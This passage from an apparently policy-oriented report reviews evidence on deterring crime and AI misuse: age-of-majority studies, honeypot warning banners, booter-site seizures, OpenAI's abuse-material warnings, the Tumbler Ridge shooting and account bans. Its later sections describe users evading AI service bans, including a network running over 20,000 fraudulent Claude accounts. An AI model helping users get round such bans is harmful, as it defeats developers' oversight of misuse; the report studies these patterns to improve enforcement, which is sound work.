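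To test this, Arora used changes in the adult age in Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, with New York and Vermont for comparison. When the adult age rose from 17 to 18, arrests of 13- to 16-year-olds for crimes associated with gangs rose by around 12 per cent, while their arrests for other offences, such as drunk driving, did not rise. The law treated these younger teenagers as juveniles before and after the change, so police had no new reason to overlook what they did. She found no significant rise in arrests of 17-year-olds, whose penalties had fallen, and attributes this to police recording less of their crime.

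This is a clever way around the recording problem, but the evidence comes from only a few states, and one of them, Rhode Island, changed its adult age for just four months. It also assumes that 13-year-olds plan around a law that won't affect them for years, while the Florida results suggest that older teenagers barely think beyond the next month. Both findings could be true if gang members are unusually well informed, or if younger boys follow older ones who stay in the gang longer.

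Studies have mostly found that the prospect of prison deters little at current levels of punishment, according to a review for the US funder Coefficient Giving. The reviewer reran many of the analyses behind the research on prison and deterrence, including work on the age of majority.

### Teenagers whom no court could punish

Most of these studies compare a lighter penalty with a heavier one. A few places have made young teenagers liable to prosecution for the first time. Before the change, those teenagers were in a position closer to that of a misuser who is exempt altogether.

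In 2010 the Danish parliament voted to lower the minimum age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14, a change that lasted 20 months. *Lowering the Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility* (Damm, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly crime rates among 14-year-olds before, during and after the change, using registers that covered 162,959 people. It found no evidence that the threat of prosecution reduced crime. Reported crime went up, most clearly among 14-year-olds who already had a record, while 13- and 15-year-olds behaved much as before.

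The increase may reflect more recording rather than more crime caused by the reform, since police have more reason to write up a case when they can prosecute a 14-year-old. Arora made this argument about the United States. Still, there is little sign of deterrence in these figures. Braakmann found no change at 15, when courts in England and Wales could generally start to impose custody.

The US states of New York (in 1978), Idaho (in 1981) and Georgia (in 1994) passed laws that sent young teenagers charged with offences such as murder and robbery to adult courts. Loeffler and Grunwald (2015) review the research on these laws in *Processed as an Adult* and report little evidence that any of them deterred the crimes they targeted.

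Before these teenagers could be prosecuted, Danish social services dealt with those who offended, and their parents presumably responded too. The Danish result suggests that adding prosecution to those consequences made little difference. We can't infer from it what would happen if nobody responded at all.

### What prosecution does to the teenager who is caught

A punishment can also change the later behaviour of the person who receives it. Criminologists call this specific deterrence, and they call the threat's effect on everyone who hears it general deterrence. An AI company that refers a 16-year-old to the police may care about both, and the evidence on each differs.

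Loeffler and Grunwald studied felony drug arrests in Chicago from 2005 to 2008, when Illinois treated 17-year-olds as adults for most felonies. They compared people arrested just before their 17th birthday with people arrested just after it. They chose drug cases because Chicago prosecutors screened most other felony charges against adults but not against juveniles, which would have made the two groups hard to compare. Those who went through the adult system were 3 to 5 per cent less likely to be rearrested for a felony within four years.

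Older studies mostly found that adult courts make teenagers 20 to 30 per cent more likely to reoffend. But those studies covered teenagers whom judges and prosecutors had picked for adult court, often because they seemed the most dangerous. Penn Arts & Sciences' *Raising Age of Majority Doesn’t Affect Teen Crime Rates* quotes Loeffler as saying that, for misdemeanours, the choice of court is unlikely to change reoffending in either direction.

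The effects were larger in Michigan. Mueller-Smith and colleagues found that adult prosecution reduced later felony cases by 0.48 per person over five years, or 20 per cent. It also cut earnings by $674 a year, or 21 per cent. People who commit less crime usually earn more, so a fall in both suggests that some of these young people were in prison, where they could neither offend nor earn. When the economists examined the parts of the adult system separately, they found that an adult conviction by itself increased later offending, but that imprisonment often offset this by keeping people out of the community. Defendants whose cases the adult court dismissed later offended less than those whose cases the juvenile court dismissed, although neither group received a sentence, which hints at specific deterrence.

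Studies that compare court with no court are less encouraging. Schrøder (2017) reports in an Aarhus University news item that 14-year-olds who went through the Danish legal system during the reform were 10 per cent more likely to reoffend within 18 months. A 2010 review for the Campbell Collaboration, which compiles research on social programmes, covered 29 experiments in which some juveniles went through the courts while others got a warning or a referral to services. On average, going to court did not reduce later offending and seems to have slightly increased it.

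The Danish and Campbell comparisons are probably more relevant than the American ones to a company deciding whether to report a teenager, because the realistic alternative to prosecution is a warning or a talk with the family rather than a different court. They are evidence against prosecuting teenagers who pose no immediate danger, but not against telling somebody. A referral about a planned attack has a different purpose, which is to stop the attack.

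### Getting caught

The Florida model also suggests which threats should work on a teenager with a short time horizon. In the extreme case of someone who cares only about today, Lee and McCrary's equations reduce to a simple rule. The person offends when

B / c > p / (1 − p)

where B is the benefit of the crime, c is the cost of a single day in custody and p is the chance of arrest. The length of the sentence has dropped out. Lee and McCrary put the chance of arrest for a serious crime at about 8 per cent, because victims report about 42 per cent of such crimes and police solve about 20 per cent of the reported ones. At 8 per cent, the right-hand side is about 0.09. Doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 0.19, so the crime has to be more than twice as rewarding to be worth it. Tripling the sentence changes nothing.

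This is a theoretical prediction, not a finding, although it agrees with the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters adults more than its severity. Lee and McCrary say their results are consistent with a moderate response to the chance of arrest, but they did not measure that response.

The best information on how teenagers judge that chance comes from Pathways to Desistance, a project that followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Anwar and Loughran found that these offenders raised their estimates of the risk only slightly after each arrest. Among young people in general, perceived risk seems even less related to actual risk. *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms* cites studies in American schools that found only small associations between the real risk of punishment and the risk children perceived.

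Most teenagers will probably learn that detection has improved only by being caught or from a friend who was. An AI company has an advantage over a police force here because it can show a user a message moments after a suspicious request.

The content of the message probably matters too. In "Scared Straight" programmes, teenagers in trouble visit a prison, where inmates describe life inside. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine American experiments with 946 participants and found that the visits did more harm than doing nothing. According to MMUPERU's *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary from a British research unit, the visits multiplied the odds of offending by between 1.6 and 1.7. If 40 per cent of teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 52 per cent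 would do so after one.

Nobody is sure why the visits backfire, but they dramatise how bad prison is without making anyone more likely to get caught. Teenagers seem to respond less to the severity of punishment than to the chance of being caught. A company that showed teenage users descriptions of prison would be copying a method that backfires.

### Young hackers

None of the age-of-majority studies measured computer crime. A teenager who breaks into a company's network from his bedroom may be less impulsive than one who gets into a fight, and he is harder to detect. Most of the evidence on teenage hackers comes from interviews.

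The best-known interviews with young cybercrime offenders are in the UK National Crime Agency's *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017). The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drug cases. Officers talked to offenders and to young people on the edge of offending, several of whom had started out on forums about cheating at video games. Often they cared less about money than about beating a technical challenge and impressing other forum members, and they thought the police were unlikely to come after them. One, who had sold tools for knocking websites offline, said a police warning would have made him stop.

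That remark has helped make the case for police visits to young hackers, but it is one person's guess about what he would have done. He also made it to the police after they had caught him. The agency had no comparison group, and hackers who were never caught may think differently. Warnings to customers of attack-for-hire websites are a better test, because researchers can count the attacks before and after the warnings.

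The interviews do fit the rest of the evidence in one respect. These teenagers were more confident of avoiding punishment than indifferent to it, like the young Dutch suspects who seemed unaware of the consequences. Their concern for reputation also complicates any threat, because a ban that the whole forum hears about could embarrass some teenagers but make others famous.

AI may have changed who belongs to this group. In 2017 a young hacker usually spent months on forums before doing serious damage, which gave parents and police time to notice. The Japanese teenagers who used a chatbot to attack companies may have needed less preparation. If so, a warning has to come earlier to work.

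### Leniency and AI misuse

The drop at the 18th birthday measures how much adult penalties add to whatever already deters teenagers. A 17-year-old who misuses a chatbot may lose the account, anger their parents, get suspended from school or be visited by the police. These risks don't change at 18, so an age-of-majority study can't measure their effect.

Suppose a teenager rates how bad each consequence of offending would be. Trouble with parents, school and police, all of which would come within days, gets 4,000 points. A juvenile sentence gets 1,000 and an adult one 3,000, but both are so distant that he gives them a tenth of their weight. The total threat is then 4,100 at 17 and 4,300 at 18, an increase of less than 5 per cent. A researcher would find almost no drop in offending at 18, even though the teenager had been frightened all along. The figures are invented, and the Florida results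 fit equally well with a teenager who cares about none of these consequences.

The studies give a rough estimate of how much extra offending leniency causes. If offending falls by 2 per cent at 18, there are about 102 offences under juvenile penalties for every 100 under adult ones. If it falls by 12 per cent, the top of Lovett's range, there are about 114. So if AI misuse resembles the crimes in these studies, stricter refusals for minors would be making up for about 2 to 14 extra acts per hundred. That is a modest reason to refuse more requests from teenagers, and it has to be weighed against the homework and curious questions that the refusals would also block.

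Short time horizons are a better reason, but they don't end at 18. The Florida curve is smooth at that age, which means 18-year-olds facing adult prison behaved almost exactly like 17-year-olds who weren't. A developer worried about young people who ignore distant penalties should be nearly as worried about 19-year-olds, whom ChatGPT's teenage limits don't cover.

Enforcement is likely to deter teenagers more when it is quick and visible. A prosecution that starts a year after the offence will probably do little to deter a 15-year-old, whether the court is harsh or lenient. Closing the account the same evening and telling a parent might do much more. Nobody has yet tested this on an AI product.

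## Do warnings, arrests and site seizures deter anonymous offenders online?

A company can easily show a warning to a user whose name it doesn't know. Researchers have tried warnings on people breaking into computers, and police have bought adverts aimed at people looking to buy a cyberattack. Police have also seized websites that sell such attacks and arrested some of their owners. Most of the people these efforts reached were anonymous to those counting them, so these cases resemble AI misuse more closely than those in Florida's arrest records do, but it is also hard to tell who changed their behaviour.

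### Banners on hacked computers

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments with decoy computers on a university network. Intruders got in by guessing a password, usually with software that tries one after another. Some machines, chosen at random, then displayed a banner warning that the access was forbidden, that the owner was recording it and that intruders could face criminal and civil penalties. The other machines displayed no message. The first experiment had 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, and the second had 502 computers and 3,768.

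The banner made intrusions shorter but not less frequent. It did not make intruders leave at once, since almost the same share of first intrusions ended within five seconds with the banner as without it. In the first experiment, counting only the first intrusion on each machine, an intruder who was still connected was more than twice as likely to leave at any given moment if the machine had a banner. In a second analysis, the banner raised the rate of leaving by 29 per cent.

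Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when a threat makes offenders do less, or act more cautiously, without making them stop. The effect on repeat intrusions was weaker on computers with fast connections. Becker's account of crime would predict this, because a computer with a fast connection is worth more to someone who wants to launch attacks from it.

A shorter intrusion can be just as harmful, because installing malicious software takes only seconds. What intruders do while connected matters more. *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) examined whether they typed any commands. This banner said only that the system was under continuous surveillance and threatened no penalty. The trial covered 660 computers and 2,942 intrusions. *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement*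 (2015), a summary by START, the research centre that published the team's findings, gives an average of 4.48 intrusions per computer with the banner and 4.44 without it, so again the banner did not reduce the number of intrusions.

Among intruders who stayed at least 50 seconds, those who saw a warning banner were 8 per cent less likely to type commands. The difference was clearest at the second intrusion on a machine where nobody had typed anything during the first. Intruders typed commands in 38 per cent of these cases with the banner and 47 per cent without it. The banner did not restrain intruders where somebody had typed commands the first time, as the figures were then 67 per cent with the banner and 63 per cent without.

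Both favourable results come from part of the sample, and the banner may have affected who ended up in that part. If the banner drives off cautious intruders within the first 50 seconds, those who remain will be bolder than those who remain on a machine without it, and the trial will understate the effect. The trial could also overstate it. Wilson and his co-authors claimed only "modest support" for restrictive deterrence, which seems about right.

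Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, asked whether a warning banner's effect depends on how much control the intruder has. Some intruders had an ordinary user's privileges, while others had taken over the administrator's account and could do anything on the machine. The banner made intruders with ordinary privileges less likely to move around the system or change file permissions, but it made no difference to those with full control. That might worry a developer, because intruders with full control can do the most damage. The trial doesn't establish why they ignored the banner. They may have been more skilled or had more to gain.

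Criminologists have disagreed about how to read that result. Testa's team concluded that banners work against intruders with limited privileges and recommended different policies for different intruders. In *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, a commentary in the same journal issue, Holt (2017) read the findings as suggesting that a banner does not deter intruders, particularly those with administrative privileges.

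None of these measures counts harm to other people. Bertrand Sobesto, a co-author of all three trials, counted some of it in his doctoral dissertation, *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior* (2015). He examined the attacks that intruders launched from the decoys against other computers, including attempts to guess passwords and to knock systems offline. He concluded from these crimes that "it appears that deterrence does not work". He also found that surveillance had no significant effect on attack sessions overall, although it changed behaviour originating from a few countries.

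A visible administrator may deter intruders better than a warning banner. *Surveillance in Cyberspace* is a thesis based on another randomised trial at a large US university. The trial varied whether an intruder could see other users on the system. When one of those users was an administrator, intrusions were fewer and shorter. Nagin's explanation of why police on the street deter crime would fit this result, because a logged-in administrator could end the intrusion at any moment, while a banner only mentions someone who may or may not be watching.

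### Whether anybody read the banner

These trials can show deterrence only if a person saw the message. Maimon was confident that people had: "These are people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer" (Roberts 2014, *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*, University of Maryland press release).

Later evidence makes that doubtful. Other researchers repeated the experiment on the same university network for a year from June 2018. Some machines displayed the warning, some displayed no message, and a new third group displayed Latin filler text exactly as long as the warning. The filler could help show whether intruders left because they understood the threat or because the text confused their software. Neither text shortened the intrusions. Most of the connections did not request the kind of session in which a person types commands.

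In a second year-long experiment, the same researchers made intruders solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to tell people from software, before any message appeared. The number of humans was orders of magnitude lower than earlier studies had assumed.

A warning banner can cut short an automated intrusion without deterring anyone. After gaining access, a script typically looks for the symbol that marks a command prompt, to check whether the machine is usable. Some scripts read only a fixed number of characters, so a long banner can keep them from reaching the prompt, and they disconnect. A criminologist might mistake the early disconnection for a response to the threat.

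The replication does not prove that this happened in 2011, because the mix of people and scripts could have changed in seven years. Somebody may also use a script to guess the password and then log in personally. But the original design favoured scripts, since each decoy rejected at least 150 guesses before letting anyone in. The banner trials are therefore weak evidence either way on whether warnings deter people.

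Warnings from AI developers could also go unseen. A person who types a request into a chatbot will probably see the reply, but a program that sends thousands of requests through an API may discard any reply it can't use, including a warning. If a misuser leaves an agent running overnight, the agent may receive a warning that the misuser doesn't see.

### Reaching people while they search

Prichard and colleagues tested warnings by building decoy pornography websites. They showed a warning to some of the visitors who tried to reach sexual material of borderline legality, and those visitors were less likely to continue than those who saw none. The visitors were anonymous members of the public, and clicking a doubtful link is very different from committing a serious offence. Even so, the design avoids the main weakness of the hacking studies, because the warnings reached people and the researchers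 could see whether those people turned back.

Police have tried something similar on the customers of booters, websites that knock other people's internet services offline for a fee. A booter floods the target with more traffic than it can handle, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of teenagers who disrupt an online school exam or throw an opponent out of a video game. Police prefer prevention to prosecution because they believe that most customers are minors. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

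From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning that these attacks are illegal, which appeared when people in the UK searched for related terms. Collier and colleagues evaluated the campaign in 2019, and a paper by Vu, Collier and colleagues summarises the results. The number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, and their apparent effect ended soon after they stopped.

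Comparing countries gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a worldwide change in the booter business should have affected other countries too. The evidence also concerns people rather than scripts, probably including many of the young people whom the law treats leniently. But it comes from one campaign in one country, and the adverts were not assigned at random. Researchers also counted attacks by the victim's location, not the attacker's, so the result makes sense only if British customers often attack British targets, which is plausible for gamers and schoolchildren. When other European countries later used such adverts, the short-term effects were mixed.

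The adverts may have worked by correcting a mistake about the law rather than by frightening people who already knew it. They may also have made booters harder to find, since booters were advertising on search engines too. A warning elsewhere could have the first effect if its readers were similarly mistaken about the law, but it would not have the second.

Moneva and colleagues found in 2022 that adverts with a social appeal drew more engagement than adverts with legal threats. But a person can click on an advert out of curiosity and still order the attack, so the most engaging wording may not be the one that prevents the most crime.

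### Seizing the sites

Taking a booter offline stops customers from using it, even if they don't fear punishment. In December 2018, an international police operation seized 15 booter domains, immediately put eight booters out of business and led to three arrests. Collier and colleagues measured the effect with decoys that record attacks and with the attack totals that booters publish. Kopp and colleagues paid booters to attack the researchers' own systems and examined traffic from internet providers and exchange points. Both teams found that attack volumes fell but recovered within weeks.

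Four years later the FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave on 5 May 2023 targeted 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
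| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |

Operators who relaunched seized sites usually kept the old name and changed the ending of the address. After the first wave of seizures, the relaunched sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the seized ones had.

The number of attacks recovered anyway. Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent and that the reduction lasted about six weeks at most. Two of their four data sets came from decoys, Hopscotch and AmpPot, that pose as machines attackers can bounce traffic off. The others were alerts from customers of NETSCOUT, a network security company, and the booters' own published totals. They fitted a regression to each series, allowing for the trend and the time of year, and included Christmas 2021, when police seized nothing,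 as a comparison.

The table converts their coefficients into percentages. For example, a coefficient of −0.50 means that attacks fell to e^(−0.50), or about 61 per cent, of the expected number. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. UDP attacks include the bounced attacks that booters specialise in, while TCP attacks mostly come from other sources.

| Data | First wave, December 2022 | Christmas 2021, no seizures | Second wave, May 2023 |
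|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39%* | −37%* | +27% |
| AmpPot | −43%* | +24% | −33% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | −16%* | −18%* | +3% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | −1% | −20%* | +3% |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | −9% | 0% |

The middle column shows that in two of the data sets, attacks fell about as far below expectation at a Christmas without seizures as at the one with them. Police tend to act at Christmas because gamers are at home then, attacking one another online, but dips in attacks are also common at that time of year. Vu and his co-authors therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They still think the seizures had an effect, because in 2022 attacks fell significantly in all four data sets at the same time, which did not happen in 2021, and because the fall was in the type of attack that booters sell.

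For the second wave, one of the two noisy decoy series rose and the other fell, while the steadier series hardly changed. The decoy figures are too uncertain to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

Some of the demand presumably went to other sellers. Two large booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Unlike a large survivor in 2018, they did not absorb the seized sites' customers. Small new booters opened instead. A quarter of the roughly 650,000 internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, so many customers already knew of more than one site.

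### Fear and inconvenience

Attacks may fall after a seizure because people are deterred, or because the seizure has disrupted their access and they temporarily lack the means to attack. Disruption should fade once customers can buy attacks elsewhere, while deterrence should last longer because frightened customers would avoid new sites too. On this test, the booter seizures look mostly like disruption, at least for customers.

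Everybody who tried to visit a seized site saw a police page explaining the seizure and the law, so the operation also warned visitors from hundreds of thousands of internet addresses, but attacks still recovered. The British adverts seemed to hold attacks down while they ran, possibly because they reached people who had not yet bought anything, whereas the police page mostly reached existing customers. But total attack counts don't show whether newcomers replaced customers who quit, so some of the people who saw the page may well have stopped.

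Police also tried to frighten customers directly. The NCA set up fake booters, waited for people to register and then showed them a warning. Officers visited a small number of them in person. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. On 30 December 2022 they attracted about a third as many visits as the seized and resurrected sites combined, but within about a week they were mostly inactive. In March 2023 the NCA revealed that the sites existed, which could make customers suspicious of every other booter.

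Some people's beliefs changed. Vu and colleagues read some 1,700 posts from Hack Forums, a meeting place for amateur hackers. Five years earlier, members had mocked the British police for lacking the skill to catch anyone, but now some wrote that they feared arrest, and the claim that booters are legal had become much rarer. There were few such posts, and people who expect police to be reading may choose their words carefully. Still, years of repeated operations may have raised the perceived risk in a way that a single seizure would not.

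Police do arrest booter operators, so the operators had more to fear than their customers, and some behaved accordingly. Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first wave never came back. One operator wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that the income was risky and more police action was on its way. Another put his source code up for sale, and someone in the same business was soon advertising for freelance programming work. A few booters had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave. Even here, deterrence is hard to separate from lost business, because an operator who has lost his website and most of his customers may leave for commercial reasons.

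The arrests and seizures happened together, so we can't tell what the arrests alone would have achieved. Vu's team suspects that arresting one seller in a market like this mostly helps competing sellers.

Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a detectable proxy, a relay that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. More careful customers may have stayed away once they heard about the seizures, but most of those who came had left an address that police could try to trace. They had escaped punishment largely because police had chosen not to pursue them. A notice that their address has been recorded could be both true and alarming to them, though a professional who hides his location has less reason to believe it.

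Drug markets on the dark web are a useful comparison because their customers are mostly adults and take more trouble to hide. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied a police operation that closed several of these markets at once in November 2014, and found that its impact was limited in scope and duration. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, but prices did not rise, which suggests that buyers could still find enough supply. When police later seized another market, AlphaBay, many of its users moved to Hansa without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. The seizure had evidently not deterred those users from buying drugs online, but their move gave investigators a chance to identify them. Displacement can therefore help the police if they already control the site people move to.

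AI developers have no equivalent of Hansa, the darknet market that Dutch police secretly ran in 2017 while users moved there from AlphaBay, a market that had been shut down. When a user leaves ChatGPT for a model running on their own computer, nobody is monitoring what they do with it.

### A refusal that carries a warning

When a model refuses a request, the developer can add a warning at almost no extra cost. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced such a system for people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help".

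According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT's warning message explains the consequences and where to find help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI took advice from organisations including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who has independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

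The measurements OpenAI published that day concern a new image classifier, not the warnings. The company estimates that the classifier flags 48 per cent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tools while finding about as many abusive ones, so an image it flags is about twice as likely to show abuse. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed that 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. Better detection could make a warning more credible, because abuse is more likely to be noticed, but these figures don't measure how many people stop after reading one.

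The booter adverts are an imperfect guide to how well other warnings will work. Many booter customers thought they were doing nothing illegal, so a single sentence could correct them. Hardly anyone who searches for child abuse images can believe that. OpenAI's warning has to work in some other way, perhaps by making the person feel observed or by reaching someone who already wanted to stop. A warning about the law might do more to deter a teenager who asks for a fake nude of a classmate and thinks of it as a prank.

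Unlike most of the measures considered so far, the offer of help does not depend on fear. It could reach someone abroad whom no court will try, or a 15-year-old who expects no punishment. It might even reach a man who plans to die in an attack, if part of him would rather be talked out of it. We don't know how many people would accept it, and we have no reason to expect it to influence a fraud ring, whose members don't see their income as a problem.

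The pause, by contrast, removes access to ChatGPT for a day whether or not the person, or the person's software, has read the message. After the booter seizures, one customer's program, probably a reseller's, was behind a six-week surge of around 500 attack requests a day to a seized site. The program apparently did not detect that police controlled the site, and no wording would have deterred it. Its requests failed because the service was gone.

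Adding a warning does not make the model refuse more requests, but it makes each mistaken refusal worse for lawful users. A survivor of abuse trying to describe what happened, or a researcher who studies offenders, may shrug off an ordinary refusal, but it is harder to ignore being accused of looking for abuse images and then losing the account for a day. A developer should require stronger evidence to threaten a user than to decline a request. An offer of help, worded so that it also makes sense to a victim, needs less evidence than a threat. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since it joined Anthropic and Google in commissioning guidance on how AI systems should respond when users disclose abuse.

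Threats can also lose their effect. Young offenders in the Pathways study lowered their estimate of the risk whenever they got away with something, and a user who receives the same warning ten times with no consequence will probably do the same. OpenAI's escalating penalties are a sensible precaution against this, as long as the company applies them. The British adverts had no lasting effect, so a developer would probably have to keep warning people for as long as it wanted the benefit. That is easier for a company that can attach the warning to every refusal than for a police force that pays for each advert.

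OpenAI could find out how much the warnings add by randomising them. It could give some flagged users a plain refusal, others a refusal with a legal warning and others a refusal with an offer of help, and then count how many try again within a month. Suppose that 30 per cent of users try again after a plain refusal and that a warning would lower this to 24 per cent. A trial with about 850 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If there are ethical objections to withholding an offer of help, the company could compare different wordings instead.

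People who don't try again are harder to track. They may have given up, opened a new account or moved to another company's model, and OpenAI can't distinguish these cases from ChatGPT activity alone. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. These signals might reveal some of the people who moved to another participating service, but not those who switched to an open-weight model at home.

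## What do bans, police referrals and cross-border action achieve without a credible threat of punishment?

Bans and police referrals can stop people who don't fear punishment, if the AI developer notices them in time. The hardest cases are attackers who expect to die and people in countries that will not extradite them.

### Attackers who expect to die

Many mass attackers are suicidal. In an FBI study of 63 active shooters, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) found that 48 per cent had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour at some point before the attack. The threat of prison might still have deterred some of them, since a person can feel suicidal one month and want to live the next. Mother Jones (2026) describes chat logs in which the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts but also asked what legal consequences school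 shooters had faced.

The FBI study also found that 56 per cent of the shooters had revealed their intentions to somebody beforehand. Practitioners call this leakage, and it gives other people a chance to act even when a threat of punishment would be useless. In threat assessment, a team with mental health and police experience collects what family, teachers and colleagues know about a worrying person and decides what to do, which may mean treatment or taking away a gun rather than an arrest. In 2021 the US Secret Service examined 67 plots against American schools that were stopped between 2006 and 2018, often because a classmate had spoken up. Some of those plotters might have backed out anyway, but we can't tell how many from foiled plots alone.

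Chatbots could give such teams more evidence, because a person planning an attack may write to one for months. A Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, according to court documents that Mother Jones cites. But usually only the company can see a conversation with its chatbot, whereas a classmate can report a worrying social media post. Sometimes the company doesn't look either, and more than nine million people used ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep their conversations from OpenAI. One practitioner told Mother Jones that most of his half-dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned violence at work.

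### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. After human reviewers examined the account, the company banned it but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

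About a dozen employees had looked at the conversations, and some wanted to contact the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Company leaders overruled them. O'Leary's letter does not mention the disagreement.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the secondary school and killed five pupils, an educational assistant and finally herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found she had opened a second account. It already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it had missed her.

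Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They had also once confiscated guns there and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. She had been hospitalized involuntarily as well. Police might have filed a report from OpenAI without acting on it, or the report might have led someone to connect these incidents in the eight months before the attack. If officers had visited her that June, they might have found no crime to charge her with, so the useful responses would probably have been psychiatric care and keeping her away from guns.

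The ban closed one account, and a Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk by cutting ties and leaving her to use another chatbot. That is an anonymous person's guess about motive, but banning a user without telling anyone else does warn the user, who can be more careful next time, and the company can no longer see what the user is planning. Leaving the account open would have been worse if the model had gone on helping her. If the company refers the user to police at the same time as the ban, it can stop helping the user while somebody else keeps watch.

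O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss an attack's target, means and timing before the company could refer the case. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags.

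Some of this was under way before the letter. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria. When a company lowers its threshold, it still holds older cases that would now qualify. Her commitments do not include reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter test, although that would have been an easy way to find people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

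### How often banned users return

Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April post on its enforcement gives a figure for how many banned users return. In the post, OpenAI says only that it may ban a person's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. A threat assessment source with decades of experience told Mother Jones that evading bans is something "we've seen a lot". In one recent case, someone who had evaded a ban used a chatbot to write threats quickly, then sent them to victims from at least ten email accounts. But practitioners mostly meet the people who persisted, so they probably overestimate how common evasion is.

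Organised users return after bans on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic described commercial networks that resold access to Claude in places where it is not available. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed with new ones.

How much a ban achieves depends on two delays. If a banned user takes r days to open a new account, and the company takes d days to notice the new one, then over many rounds the user is locked out for this share of the time:

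r / (r + d)

If a banned teenager takes ten days to find another phone number and the company catches them again 20 days later, bans keep them off the service a third of the time. A fraud ring that returns in a day and goes unnoticed for 30 is locked out about 3 per cent of the time. Against the ring, faster detection helps the company far more than making sign-up slightly harder. If detection took one day instead of 30, the ring would be locked out half the time.

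The formula suits fraud, where each day on the service brings in money. It works poorly for a single attack, because the attacker may need only one evening with the model. In that case, a ban has to keep the person out completely or delay them long enough for somebody to reach them.

A company could estimate how many returning users it misses by using two separate ways of spotting them, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose matching devices finds 300 returning users, matching payment details finds 200, and 60 people are on both lists. The payment check found a fifth of the people on the device list. If it also found a fifth of all returning users, there are about 1,000, and the company has missed 560. Careful people will avoid both checks, so the true number would probably be higher. Even a rough estimate would be more useful than a count of closed accounts, which can rise just because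 the same people keep coming back.

### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead and can't go to prison or pay damages, so survivors and families have sued OpenAI. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The plaintiffs allege negligence, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

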